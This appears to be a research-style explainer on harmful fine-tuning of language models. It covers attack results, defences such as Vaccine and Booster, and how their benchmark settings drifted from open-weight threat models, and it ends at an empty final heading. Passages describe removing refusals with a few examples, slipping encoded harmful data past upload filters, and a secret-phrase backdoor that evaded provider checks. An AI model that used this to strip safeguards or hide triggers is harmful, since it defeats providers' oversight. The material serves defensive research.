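# The standard harmful fine-tuning test: its origin in fine-tuning services and what it can show about open-weight models

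## How fine-tuning weakens safety training, and who controls it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the network to predict enormous amounts of text, which leaves it able to continue almost any document, including a dangerous one. They then train it to act as an assistant and to decline certain requests. The part of this later stage that teaches the model to decline is called safety training, or "alignment" in much of the literature. It usually combines imitation of example answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training strengthens those that human raters, or a model standing in for them, score highly. The model then answers some requests with a refusal, such as replying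 that it cannot help when asked how to break into a house.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. A software firm might fine-tune a chat model on its old support tickets so that it answers in the house style. In the usual version, each training example holds a system prompt *s* (standing instructions), a user message *u* and the answer *a* that the model should learn to give. The procedure looks for a change Δθ to the weights θ that makes those answers more probable:

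$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Fine-tuning minimises a quantity called the loss, which has no term for safety. If a change that helps with support tickets also weakens refusals, the loss doesn't penalise it. Harmful fine-tuning is any fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training, whether or not the person running it intends that.

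The formula does not specify the optimizer (the rule that converts errors into weight changes), the learning rate (roughly, the size of each change), the batch size (how many examples go into each change) or the number of steps. Someone has to choose these, and together with the loss they make up the training loop. Someone also decides whether to adjust every weight or to use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

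Who controls fine-tuning depends on how the developer offers the model. With a fine-tuning service, customers upload data and the provider trains and hosts the customised model, so customers never hold the weights. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, anyone can download the weights and run or retrain the model.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned one model through a company's service and another using downloadable weights. The first was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had opened to customer fine-tuning that August. The second was Llama-2-7b-Chat, a safety-trained model with seven billion parameters.

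Under their threat model (what the attacker and defender can each do, and what each wants), the attacker could choose any training data but did not control the training loop. They assumed the "default fine-tuning algorithms recommended/enforced by vendors", so that the results would apply to a service where the vendor runs the training. OpenAI let them set only the number of epochs (passes through the data). On Llama-2 they could have changed anything, but they stayed close to Meta's official recipe.

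They prepared three kinds of data. The first consisted of explicitly harmful requests paired with answers that comply. The second, called "identity-shifting", consisted of ten hand-written conversations in which the model takes on the persona of a totally obedient assistant without discussing anything harmful. The third was benign, mainly Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. To measure the damage, they gave each model 330 unseen harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5.

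| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (benign), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (benign), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

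(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.)

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and on Llama-2 it took five weight updates. That is too little training to teach either model much about the subjects of 330 unseen requests, so the fine-tuning probably removed a restraint and added little knowledge. OpenAI's screening of uploaded data caught none of the 100 harmful examples. A stricter filter could have caught them, since GPT-4 gave all of them the worst grade, but none of the filters the researchers tried flagged the identity-shifting set.

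Fine-tuning on benign data weakens safety less, but it is in some ways a more awkward problem because there is no attacker to catch. When the researchers raised the learning rate above the official value and used smaller batches, the same Alpaca data generally did more damage to Llama-2's safety.

### Why a few steps are enough

An overlapping group offered an explanation the following year in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). They found that Llama-2-7B-Chat begins 96.1% of its replies to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its replies were forced to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". A model that has only learned to prefer a few opening words can therefore look almost as safe as one with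 full safety training. A token-by-token comparison also showed that safety training had changed the first few tokens far more than the later ones.

A few fine-tuning updates can undo safety training. Fine-tuning the chat model on the 100 harmful examples from 2023 changed the probabilities of the first tokens most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

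This account fits harmful data well, since every harmful example rewards a compliant opening. The effect of benign data is harder to explain. Several studies suggest that safety depends on a small number of directions in the space of all weights, and an unrelated update should miss them almost entirely. A random update in *n* dimensions puts only about *d/n* of its squared length into any given *d* dimensions. For ten sensitive directions in a model with eight billion weights, that is about one part in 800 million.

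Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that real updates are not random in this way. An update may start out clear of the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them. Under their conditions, drift into those directions grows at least with the square of training time *t*, and damage grows with the square of the drift. Early in training the loss of safety therefore grows at least in proportion to

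$$\lambda\,\gamma^{2}\,t^{4}$$

where λ measures how sharply safe behaviour depends on the sensitive directions and γ how strongly the new task bends the path into them. The fourth power would explain why safety can seem intact and then fail suddenly. But the theorem takes the bending as a premise; it does not prove that every benign task has it. The main version also assumes a model that begins exactly at the optimum of its safety objective, which no real model does.

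Experiments support the idea that fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing what lies behind them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 benign examples, which weakened its refusals. They then copied the final layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned one. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the final layer's state nearly determines the next token anyway. Better evidence is that ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%, which would be hard to explain if the model had lost its ability to recognise a harmful request.

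### What happened with newer models

The weakness also appears in models released after 2023. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of two open-weight models on 100 random Alpaca examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training was aggressive, with five epochs at 2.5 times the learning rate Meta recommended for Llama-2. Llama-3.1's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, a drop that would probably lead a customer to discard the model.

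With LoRA, by contrast, the same 100 examples left harmful answers at 2.4% for Llama and 4.5% for Qwen, slightly below their starting rates, and MMLU scores barely changed. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 44.8% and 9.1%. So the damage from benign data depends heavily on choices unrelated to the data's content.

LoRA does not give the same protection against harmful data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals broke down quickly during fine-tuning on ten synthetic harmful examples with LoRA too. Larger models have not been much safer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes successful attacks on Llama 2 chat models with up to 70 billion parameters, using a memory-saving variant of LoRA, and on GPT-4, using 340 examples.

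OpenAI tested an attack on its own model, gpt-oss-120b, before releasing the weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with mild tuning of the settings the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. They changed the loss itself, which the 2023 threat model did not allow. Their wider study assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but removing refusals can be far cheaper. According to *Automated draft from LLL*, a machine-written news digest, an outside evaluator cut the refusals of the 2026 open-weight model Kimi K2.5 from 100% to 5% in about ten hours, for under $500 of computing. This account is second-hand but consistent with the results above.

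### Who controls the fine-tuning

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued that a fine-tuning service brings a closed model much closer to an open one in risk. Some of the 2023 researchers wrote the brief, drawing on their finding that the same data broke both models. The comparison was fair for attacks in 2023, but it holds less well for defences, because a provider can do things to its own model that nobody can do to a file on someone else's computer.

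To fine-tune a model through OpenAI's service, a customer uploads at least ten examples and picks a training method from a menu, as OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide describes. Customers now control more of the training than in 2023. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* lists a learning rate multiplier and the batch size as settings, alongside the number of epochs. The finished model stays on OpenAI's machines. Before anyone can deploy it, OpenAI tests it in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers fail in any of them. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the Azure service screens both the data before training and the model afterwards, against thresholds that customers cannot alter.

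| | Fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the data? | The customer, though the provider can reject examples or add its own | Whoever has the weights |
| Who chooses the loss? | The provider, which may offer a menu of methods | Whoever has the weights |
| Who chooses the optimizer? | The provider | Whoever has the weights |
| Who sets the learning rate? | The provider by default; some let the customer scale it | Whoever has the weights |
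| Who sets the number of steps? | Mostly the customer, through epochs and batch size | Whoever has the weights |
| Who hosts the result? | The provider | Whoever has the weights, or anyone they pass it to |
| Who can inspect or stop it? | The provider, before training, before deployment and during use | The original developer cannot; a hosting company can act only on copies it hosts |

Real services don't all fit the left-hand side exactly. Nebius, a company that fine-tunes and hosts open-weight models for customers, lets them directly set the learning rate and weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) and choose whether to use LoRA. Someone who dislikes its rules can download the same base model and train it elsewhere. OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning business. It stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and its remaining active customers will be unable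 to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning after OpenAI announced this, according to the software vendor Tessl.

A provider's checks can miss a harmful model. In 2023 Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of their test requests, but to 63.3% of the same requests once they added a secret phrase. An inspector who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model. In another experiment, they mixed 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones, which lowered the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning from 91.8% to 23.0%. A provider can add such examples to every fine-tuning job, whatever the customer wants, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights would leave them out.

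OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets a sensible standard for the right-hand side of the table, which is that tests of open weights should reflect the range of ways other people can modify them. Most published defences against harmful fine-tuning are tested differently. Researchers mix a small share of harmful examples into the data for a benign task, fix the training settings themselves and count the model's harmful answers after training. This reasonably imitates a provider handling a customer's upload, but it leaves open how well a defence that passes would hold up once an attacker has the weights.

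## How the provider's threat model became the default

In February 2024 two groups of researchers proposed making models resistant to harmful fine-tuning before anyone else trains them. One group was considering weights that anyone can download, while the other was considering a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers supply. Later researchers took ideas from both, and the difference between the two situations became easy to miss.

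### Starting from released weights

In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) asked what a defence must achieve when the defender may have no control over later training. Their attacker wants the harmful output itself, such as phishing messages, and can afford to fine-tune a model but not to train a comparable one from scratch. A "white box" attacker has the weights, through open release or theft, and can change the architecture, the loss or the way the model generates text. A "black box" attacker can train the model only by paying for a service that the defender runs.

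They called a model immunised if it meets three conditions, and added a fourth as optional. The first is resistance. Let *M*\* be the immunised model, *t* the number of training steps on harmful data, *f* a measure of harmfulness and φ the highest level of harmfulness the defender will accept. Strong resistance means that

$$f\big(M^{*}_{\theta[t]},\,D_{\text{harmful}}\big)\ \le\ \phi\quad\text{for every } t$$

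Under weak resistance, the model can eventually cross φ, but the defender tries to maximize the number of steps this takes so that the attack needs more resources than the attacker has.

The second condition, stability, concerns the model as released, before anyone fine-tunes it. On some reference set of harmless tasks, with *g* measuring ability, the immunised model should do about as well as the original:

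$$g\big(M_{\theta[0]},\,D_{\text{ref}}\big)\ \approx\ g\big(M^{*}_{\theta[0]},\,D_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The third condition, generalisation, requires the model to resist harmful examples that the defender did not use to build the defence, and ideally other kinds of harm. The optional condition, trainability, is that harmless fine-tuning should still work in about the same number of steps. Rosati and colleagues wanted it largely for social reasons. If nobody could fine-tune an immunised model, people with innocent purposes would have a motive to break the defence.

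Weak resistance means that an attack takes more effort, so testing with a weak attack makes any defence look good. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommended trying learning rates from too low to teach the model anything to high enough to ruin it, with as many harmful examples and epochs as possible. They also wanted researchers to attack their own defences with full knowledge of how those defences work. For instance, if a guarantee assumes ordinary gradient-based training, the tester might try Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss.

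They counted a defence as successful only if the defended model was no more harmful after the attack than the original safety-trained model had been before it. It was not enough for the model to be less harmful than an undefended model would have been after the same attack.

Their own demonstration, offered only as an illustration, fell well short of this programme. They immunised Llama-2-7b-chat and then trained it on 300 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The model still resisted the harmful training after 75 steps and kept its general abilities, but it could no longer learn harmless tasks either. The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), not reinforcement learning or direct editing of the weights.

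### Starting from a service

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) begins with a business problem for fine-tuning services, using OpenAI's as its example. It assumes that the provider is liable for harmful output from the customised model.

*Vaccine* credits its threat model to Qi and colleagues, whose 2023 attacker chose the data while the vendor ran the training loop. But it describes a narrower kind of data. Some of the most damaging runs in 2023 used only harmful examples, whereas the customer in *Vaccine* uploads a mixture in which a share *p* of the examples is harmful and the rest belong to a benign task that the customer wants the model to learn. A provider would naturally assume this, since its ordinary customers are paying for a model that does something useful.

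The defence itself came from an observation about embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents text internally. Fine-tuning on harmful data shifted the model's embeddings of its own safety-training examples, and a larger *p* shifted them further. Vaccine tries to make safety training tolerate such shifts. At each update, the procedure finds the small disturbance ε to the embeddings that would most increase the safety-training loss, and then adjusts the weights *w* to keep the loss low despite it:

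$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\ \hat f_{\epsilon}(w)$$

Here *f̂* is the loss on the safety examples and ρ limits the size of the disturbance. Each update needs two forward and backward passes through the model, so safety training takes roughly twice as much computation. The provider runs this training only once, however many customers it has. Huang and colleagues considered it impractical to use defences that act during each customer's fine-tuning, because they add computation to every job.

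So both groups wanted to put the defence into the weights before fine-tuning, but for different reasons. A defender who releases the weights has no later chance to intervene, while a provider has many but acts early to save money. The two groups could arrive at the same algorithm, but it would face very different attacks in each setting.

### How the two lines merged

The borrowing went both ways, since Rosati and colleagues drew their conditions partly from *Vaccine*, which had appeared a few weeks earlier. They classed *Vaccine* as a defence for the black-box setting. A provider in that setting, they noted, also has much cheaper options, such as filtering the data and monitoring the deployed model. They counted only two defences for the white-box setting: their own demonstration and an earlier project on "self-destructing" models for classification.

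*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes the provider's version of the problem most fully. In this version, users control only the data they upload. Providers control the training algorithm and all the settings, and may filter or alter the uploaded data. They also have their own collections of safe and harmful answers for building defences. The harmful share of the uploaded data, *p*, can be zero, so benign fine-tuning is a special case.

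The survey credits Rosati and colleagues with the two conditions it sets as goals for a defence, resistance and stability, but the terms have different meanings in the survey.

| Condition | Rosati and colleagues | Huang and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Harmfulness stays below a threshold however long the harmful training lasts, or for as many steps as possible | Harmfulness is low after "sufficient" steps on the user's dataset |
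| Stability | The released model keeps its general abilities, measured before further training | The fine-tuned model does the user's task about as well as it would without the defence |
| Generalisation | Resistance extends to harmful data the defender did not use | Not a separate goal, but the defender's harmful examples must differ from the attacker's |
| Trainability | Optional | Largely what "stability" now means |

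A provider must keep its models trainable because its customers are paying for fine-tuning. The change in how resistance is tested matters more for open-weight models. If customers can't change the training settings, the provider's own settings are the right ones to test, and there is little reason to search for the learning rate that does the most damage, but someone who has the weights can run that search.

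The standard of success also fell. *Vaccine*'s main result was a harmful score up to 9.8% lower than that of a model with ordinary safety training, after both had gone through the same kind of fine-tuning. That is a worthwhile improvement for a provider, but Rosati and colleagues had said that this kind of comparison should not count as a defence by itself.

The survey sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after the user's fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to organise methods, but it groups *Vaccine* with RepNoise and TAR, two defences designed for open weights. The category alone does not show that their designers had different attackers in mind.

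The survey also suggests how the mixed dataset spread. It quotes the attack used in each defence paper, and five of them (Vaccine, Lisa, Booster, T-Vaccine and Antidote) describe nearly the same one, in which a share *p* of the user's data is harmful. Tiansheng Huang, the survey's first author, is an author of all five. Other teams tested on purely harmful or purely benign data, so the mixture was never universal. But one productive group used it repeatedly, wrote the field's survey and maintains a public list of papers on harmful fine-tuning, which probably did a lot to make the mixture the obvious choice for newcomers.

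### Why would anyone attack their own model?

Huang and colleagues' survey gives two reasons why a user might upload harmful data. The first is to incriminate the provider. The user fine-tunes a model on harmful examples, asks it harmful questions and uses the answers as evidence, which the provider can't easily disown because they come from its own server. The survey cites SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, as the kind of regulation that could make this worthwhile. The second reason is that the user collected harmful examples by accident and either didn't filter them out or couldn't. Huang and colleagues consider accidents more common, which seems right, since the incrimination plot is speculative.

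Incrimination mostly stops making sense once the user runs the model alone, because the harmful answers then come from the user's own computer. The survey suggests that such a user might still blame the publisher for weak safety training, but it also points out that the user could take an already broken model and falsely claim to have made it from the publisher's release. No defence in the released weights can prevent that.

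A firm can still weaken a downloaded model's refusals by accident if it fine-tunes the model on uncleaned chat logs, just as it could through a service. The firm deploys the model itself, so the survey casts doubt on whether the original developer is responsible for the result. A defence built into the weights would still be useful to this firm, and the mixed dataset is a fair imitation of its situation, because the firm wants a working model, does not want to defeat the defence and will probably use ordinary settings.

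Neither motive applies to a person who wants harmful answers from the model. The survey includes the question "what is the motivation that attackers want to attack their own model", which is puzzling only if the model's owner is the victim. In Rosati and colleagues' phishing example, the victim is whoever receives the message, and the attacker has an obvious reason to remove the model's refusals.

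There is demand for models without refusals. In February 2024, Rosati and colleagues searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face and got 267 results for "uncensored", 43 for "toxic" and 21 for "evil". Many such models are for fiction or role-play, and the researchers found none explicitly trained for fraud or other crimes. The search shows that people remove safety training on purpose, but not how often they mean harm.

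The survey's other, practical reason for preferring the service setting is that, with open weights, "the defense seems to be very hard". Users control the whole process and can train for longer or with larger steps. The survey's appendix on open models is explicitly pessimistic about defence there. This difficulty is a fair reason to work on the service setting first, but it is also a reason not to assume that the results carry over to open weights.

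### What customers control in 2026

A version of the survey that cites papers from 2026 still says that users have no control over the settings. That was roughly true of OpenAI's service in 2023, when Qi and colleagues could set only the number of epochs. According to a reply in *Fine-tuning API hyperparameters*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the other settings are "now handled internally". But another thread, *Hyperparameters documentations*, dates from a month before OpenAI shut down its older fine-tuning interface in January 2024, and a reply there says that the replacement already let customers set the batch size and a learning rate multiplier as well as the epochs. If so, the assumption was out of date before *Vaccine* appeared.

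Those three settings are still the usual ones. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* also lists them, with automatic values as the default. OpenAI advises customers to start with its defaults, then raise the learning rate multiplier if training doesn't seem to be converging, or add an epoch or two if the model doesn't follow the data closely enough. An honest customer who follows this advice may therefore train more aggressively than the provider's defaults would.

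Customers can also influence the loss. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference covers direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Customers can set its beta value, which controls how heavily the loss penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. Rosati and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed safety training by swapping the better and worse answers in preference training. Testing a defence only against supervised fine-tuning at one learning rate therefore leaves out attacks that a paying customer could carry out.

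The survey's description of a service is out of date on the size and number of updates, but it is broadly right about the rest of the training loop, because the provider still decides most of it.

The survey also assumes that harmful and benign examples "cannot be separated with ease". It reports that providers such as OpenAI and Google began to filter uploads after the first published attacks; Azure also filters them. Huang and colleagues found that one moderation model missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones. For an upload of 1,000 examples with *p* = 0.1, a filter with those error rates would leave about 867 harmless examples and 8 harmful ones, cutting *p* from 10% to just under 1%.

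Eight harmful examples could still do damage, since ten were enough in 2023, although those ten weren't mixed with benign ones. The survey also describes several methods that got harmful examples past a filter by encoding or rewriting them. But a test in which 10% of the examples are openly harmful and nothing is filtered represents a provider that screens its uploads badly or not at all.

The fine-tuning service that *Vaccine* used as its example is closing in stages. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days could no longer start new fine-tuning jobs from 2 July 2026. The page also lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that Qi and colleagues attacked through the service.

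Other services give customers control closer to what they would have with open weights. Nebius lets customers set the learning rate directly and choose the batch size, the number of epochs and the warm-up, the early part of training when the learning rate rises gradually. Nebius runs the computers, but the customer makes most of the choices that the survey assigns to the provider.

Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab launched in October 2025, is harder still to classify. Customers write their own training loop and run it on their own computers. The loop sends requests to the company's machines, which compute gradients, update the weights and generate text. Customers choose the loss, the learning rate and the number of steps, and they can download the trained LoRA weights.

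While a job is running, a company in this position can inspect the data and stop the training. It can't easily mix in safety examples or constrain the updates, because the customer's program determines each update. Once customers have the LoRA weights, they can combine them with the public base model and run the result anywhere, so a repair to the company's own copy would not affect theirs. For testing a defence, such a customer is much more like someone with open weights than like the user in the survey, although the company can watch the training. A defence in the base model would have to withstand whatever training loop the customer writes, so testing it calls for the wide search over attacks that Rosati and colleagues recommended.

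Some recent work does start from the stronger attacker. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the training settings and has a limited budget. It reports greater resistance to harmful fine-tuning in both service and open-weight settings. It also identifies a weakness in earlier immunisation methods, which were designed to slow harmful training by giving the loss a curvature that hinders optimisation. The harmful loss can still fall quickly if it is steep near the released weights, so the new method is designed to flatten it there as well.

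## The standard recipe, step by step

The standard recipe imitates the two stages of a fine-tuning service. A researcher safety-trains a model, as a provider would, and fine-tunes it on the kind of data a customer might upload. The researcher then measures how often the model gives harmful answers and how well it does the customer's task.

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the test that several later papers follow closely. Its defence, also called Booster, changes the safety training but not the customer's fine-tuning. Most of the test comes from *Vaccine*, an earlier paper by three of the same researchers.

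### The model and its safety training

The default model is the base version of Llama2-7B, which Meta trained only to predict text. It has no safety training, so the researcher has to add some. This matches the situation of a provider that builds its own models. It also suits the defence, Booster, which is a safety training method and can't be applied to a model that someone else has already finished.

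The training data comes from BeaverTails, a public collection of more than 300,000 questions and answers that people labelled for 14 categories of harm. Huang and colleagues used a version that Rosati and colleagues had enriched for their work on harmful fine-tuning. In safety training, the model learns to imitate safe answers, mostly refusals, to 5,000 harmful questions, and goes through the full set 20 times. This is much lighter safety training than a commercial chat model gets, because it includes no reinforcement learning.

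Training with Booster also requires harmful examples, and the researchers used 5,000 harmful questions with answers that comply. These follow the same distribution as the harmful examples in the customer's data, though the researchers say they are different examples. A provider could collect harmful examples in advance, but it couldn't count on them resembling a customer's so closely.

### The customer's data

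Four public datasets stand in for the task that the customer wants the model to learn.

| Dataset | What the model learns to do | What counts as success | Test items in *Booster* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (the default) | Label a sentence from a film review positive or negative | The right label | 872 |
| AGNEWS | Sort a news article into one of four topics | The right topic | 1,000 |
| GSM8K | Solve school arithmetic problems stated in words | The right final answer | 1,000 |
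| AlpacaEval | Follow general instructions, imitating GPT-4's answers | A ChatGPT model's rating of the answer | 122 |

A business might plausibly want to sort reviews or articles, and the first three tasks have a single right answer, so success is easy to count.

The researcher then mixes in harmful examples from BeaverTails. By default the dataset has *n* = 1,000 examples and a harmful ratio of *p* = 0.1, so it contains 900 film reviews and 100 harmful questions with answers that comply. (AlpacaEval has too little training data for this, so its total is 700.) *Vaccine* argues for concentrating on low ratios because a provider's ordinary screening would detect a high one more easily, though the test itself includes no screening.

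Counting examples understates how much of the training is harmful. The model learns to produce one word from each film review, while a harmful answer is usually a few sentences long. So the 100 harmful examples probably contain most of the text the model learns to write.

### The fine-tuning run

The researcher trains the model on this mixture using ordinary supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. *Vaccine* cites "resource constraints" as the reason for using LoRA. A provider has a similar reason to use it, since it can keep one copy of the large model and store only a small set of added matrices for each customer.

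In *Booster*'s timings, ordinary safety training takes about 32 minutes and Booster's version about 112. The extra time is needed only once, because Booster adds nothing to each customer's fine-tuning run, which takes about six minutes.

The optimizer is AdamW, which adapts the size of the change to each weight separately. The learning rate is 0.00001, usually written 1e-5, which is a fiftieth of the rate in the safety training. Each update uses a batch of 10 examples, so one pass through the data takes 100 updates, and 20 passes take

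$$\frac{1000}{10}\times 20 = 2000 \text{ updates}$$

A batch contains one harmful example on average. If the examples are in random order, about 35% of batches contain none. Over the whole run the model trains on each of the 100 harmful examples 20 times.

Some less visible settings also affect the result. In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues merged the matrices from safety training into the model's weights and started a fresh set for the customer, much as a service would if it offered everyone the same safety-trained model. With their defence, 48.9% of answers were harmful using a fresh set, compared with 55.2% when they kept training the original set. This difference is almost as large as the effect of the defence itself, which lowered the share from 55.7% to 48.9%.

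### The two measurements

To measure safety, the researcher gives the fine-tuned model 1,000 unseen harmful instructions from BeaverTails. The BeaverTails moderation model then classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. The harmful score is the percentage of unsafe answers, so lower is better.

This differs slightly from a refusal rate, because a meaningless answer would probably also count as safe. Huang and colleagues got such answers while designing Booster, when they tried a loss that directly pushed the model away from harmful answers. The model often ended up repeating a single word whatever the prompt.

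Fine-tune accuracy is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on unseen examples of the task the customer is paying for. The test includes it because a provider could otherwise get a low harmful score by refusing to train on the customer's upload at all, which would make the service useless.

BeaverTails supplies the safety examples, the defender's harmful examples, the customer's harmful examples and the test questions. A low harmful score therefore shows that a defence works when the customer's harmful examples closely resemble the defender's. It is weak evidence for the generalisation that Rosati and colleagues wanted.

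A harmful score also means little outside its own experiment. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) measured a score of 55.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before doing any training of their own. They counted an answer as harmful if the classifier gave any category of harm a probability above 0.4. Guo and colleagues had found harmful answers only 6.2% of the time in the same model, using different questions and a different grading method. The useful figure is the difference between two models graded in the same way.

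### What Booster kept from Vaccine

Most of the settings for the customer's fine-tuning passed unchanged from one paper to the other. The safety training changed a good deal.

| | *Vaccine* (February 2024) | *Booster* (September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful ratio *p* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning examples *n* | 1,000 (5,000 for GSM8K) | 1,000 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | AdamW |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 1e-5 |
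| Epochs on SST2 | 20 | 20 |
| Batch size | 5 | 10 |
| Updates on SST2 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| LoRA rank (the size of the added matrices) | 8 | 32 |
| Safety training | Safe answers from BeaverTails, 50 epochs at 1e-3 | Rosati and colleagues' version, 20 epochs at 5e-4 |
| Harmful examples for the defender | None | 5,000 |
| Harmful test questions | 500 | 1,000 |
| Harmful score, ordinary safety training → defence | 55.2 → 48.2 | 33.7 → 8.3 |
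| Fine-tune accuracy, ordinary safety training → defence | 94.4 → 93.8 | 93.1 → 93.2 |

Much of the drop in harmful score from 48.2 to 8.3 over seven months comes from differences in the test, not from progress. In *Vaccine*, the model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers 48.6% of the time even when the customer's data was entirely benign. Making a tenth of the data harmful added only 6.6 points. The safety training had evidently taught the model little, so there was little for an attack to undo.

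In *Booster*, the same comparison gives 1.3% with benign data and 33.7% with the mixture. This is a much better test, because nearly all of the harmful score now comes from the harmful data. The change of safety examples is the most likely explanation, though the learning rate and LoRA rank also changed. Under the new conditions, Vaccine scored 28.3%, which is 5.4 points lower than ordinary safety training and about the same advantage as before.

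The GSM8K test became far milder between *Vaccine* and *Booster*. For *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples for 50 epochs, or 50,000 updates, because the task takes longer to learn. *Booster* uses only 2,000 updates. Accuracy with ordinary safety training was about 23% in *Vaccine* and about 15% in *Booster*. A customer who got 15% would probably want to train for longer, which would also give the harmful examples more time to affect the model.

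### How Booster works

Huang and colleagues first fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama2-7B on purely harmful data and, separately, on purely benign SST2 data. The harmful data quickly lowered the model's harmful loss, which measures how little probability the model assigns to harmful answers, and the harmful score rose. The SST2 data slightly raised the harmful loss and hardly affected the score. They concluded that the damage comes from the updates on harmful examples, and they set out to make those updates less effective.

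Let *w* be the model's weights, *f*(*w*) the loss on the safety examples and *h*(*w*) the loss on the defender's harmful examples. Booster looks for weights that solve

$$\min_{w}\; f(w)+\lambda\left(h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇*h*(*w*) points in the direction in which the harmful loss rises fastest. Subtracting it moves the weights the way an attacker's training would, and dividing it by its length gives the step a fixed size, α. The large bracket is the amount by which one simulated harmful step lowers the harmful loss. Booster penalizes that amount while still teaching the model to refuse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The defaults are λ = 5 and α = 0.1.

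For a small step, the bracket has a simpler form, which *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* derives for a very similar defence:

$$h(w)-h\!\left(w-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|}\right)\approx \alpha\,\|\nabla h(w)\|$$

So Booster roughly penalises the steepness of the harmful loss at the weights the provider is about to use. If the loss is nearly flat there, a harmful example produces only a small gradient.

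Each update of the safety training needs three gradients: one for the safety examples, one for the harmful examples, and one for the harmful examples again after the simulated step. An exact calculation would also need to track how the simulated step changes with the weights, but Huang and colleagues leave this out because it takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Computing three gradients is why Booster's safety training takes over three times as long as ordinary safety training.

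The formula doesn't require the harmful loss to be high. In the experiments, Booster's model began fine-tuning with a relatively low loss on the harmful examples, and that loss fell slowly. With ordinary safety training, the loss began high but fell steeply, and by 2,000 updates it was well below Booster's. Booster slows the learning of harmful answers but doesn't remove the model's ability to give them. It also simulates only a single step, while the customer's run has 2,000, and the objective doesn't directly control how steep the loss becomes after the weights have moved.

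### What the 8.3 establishes

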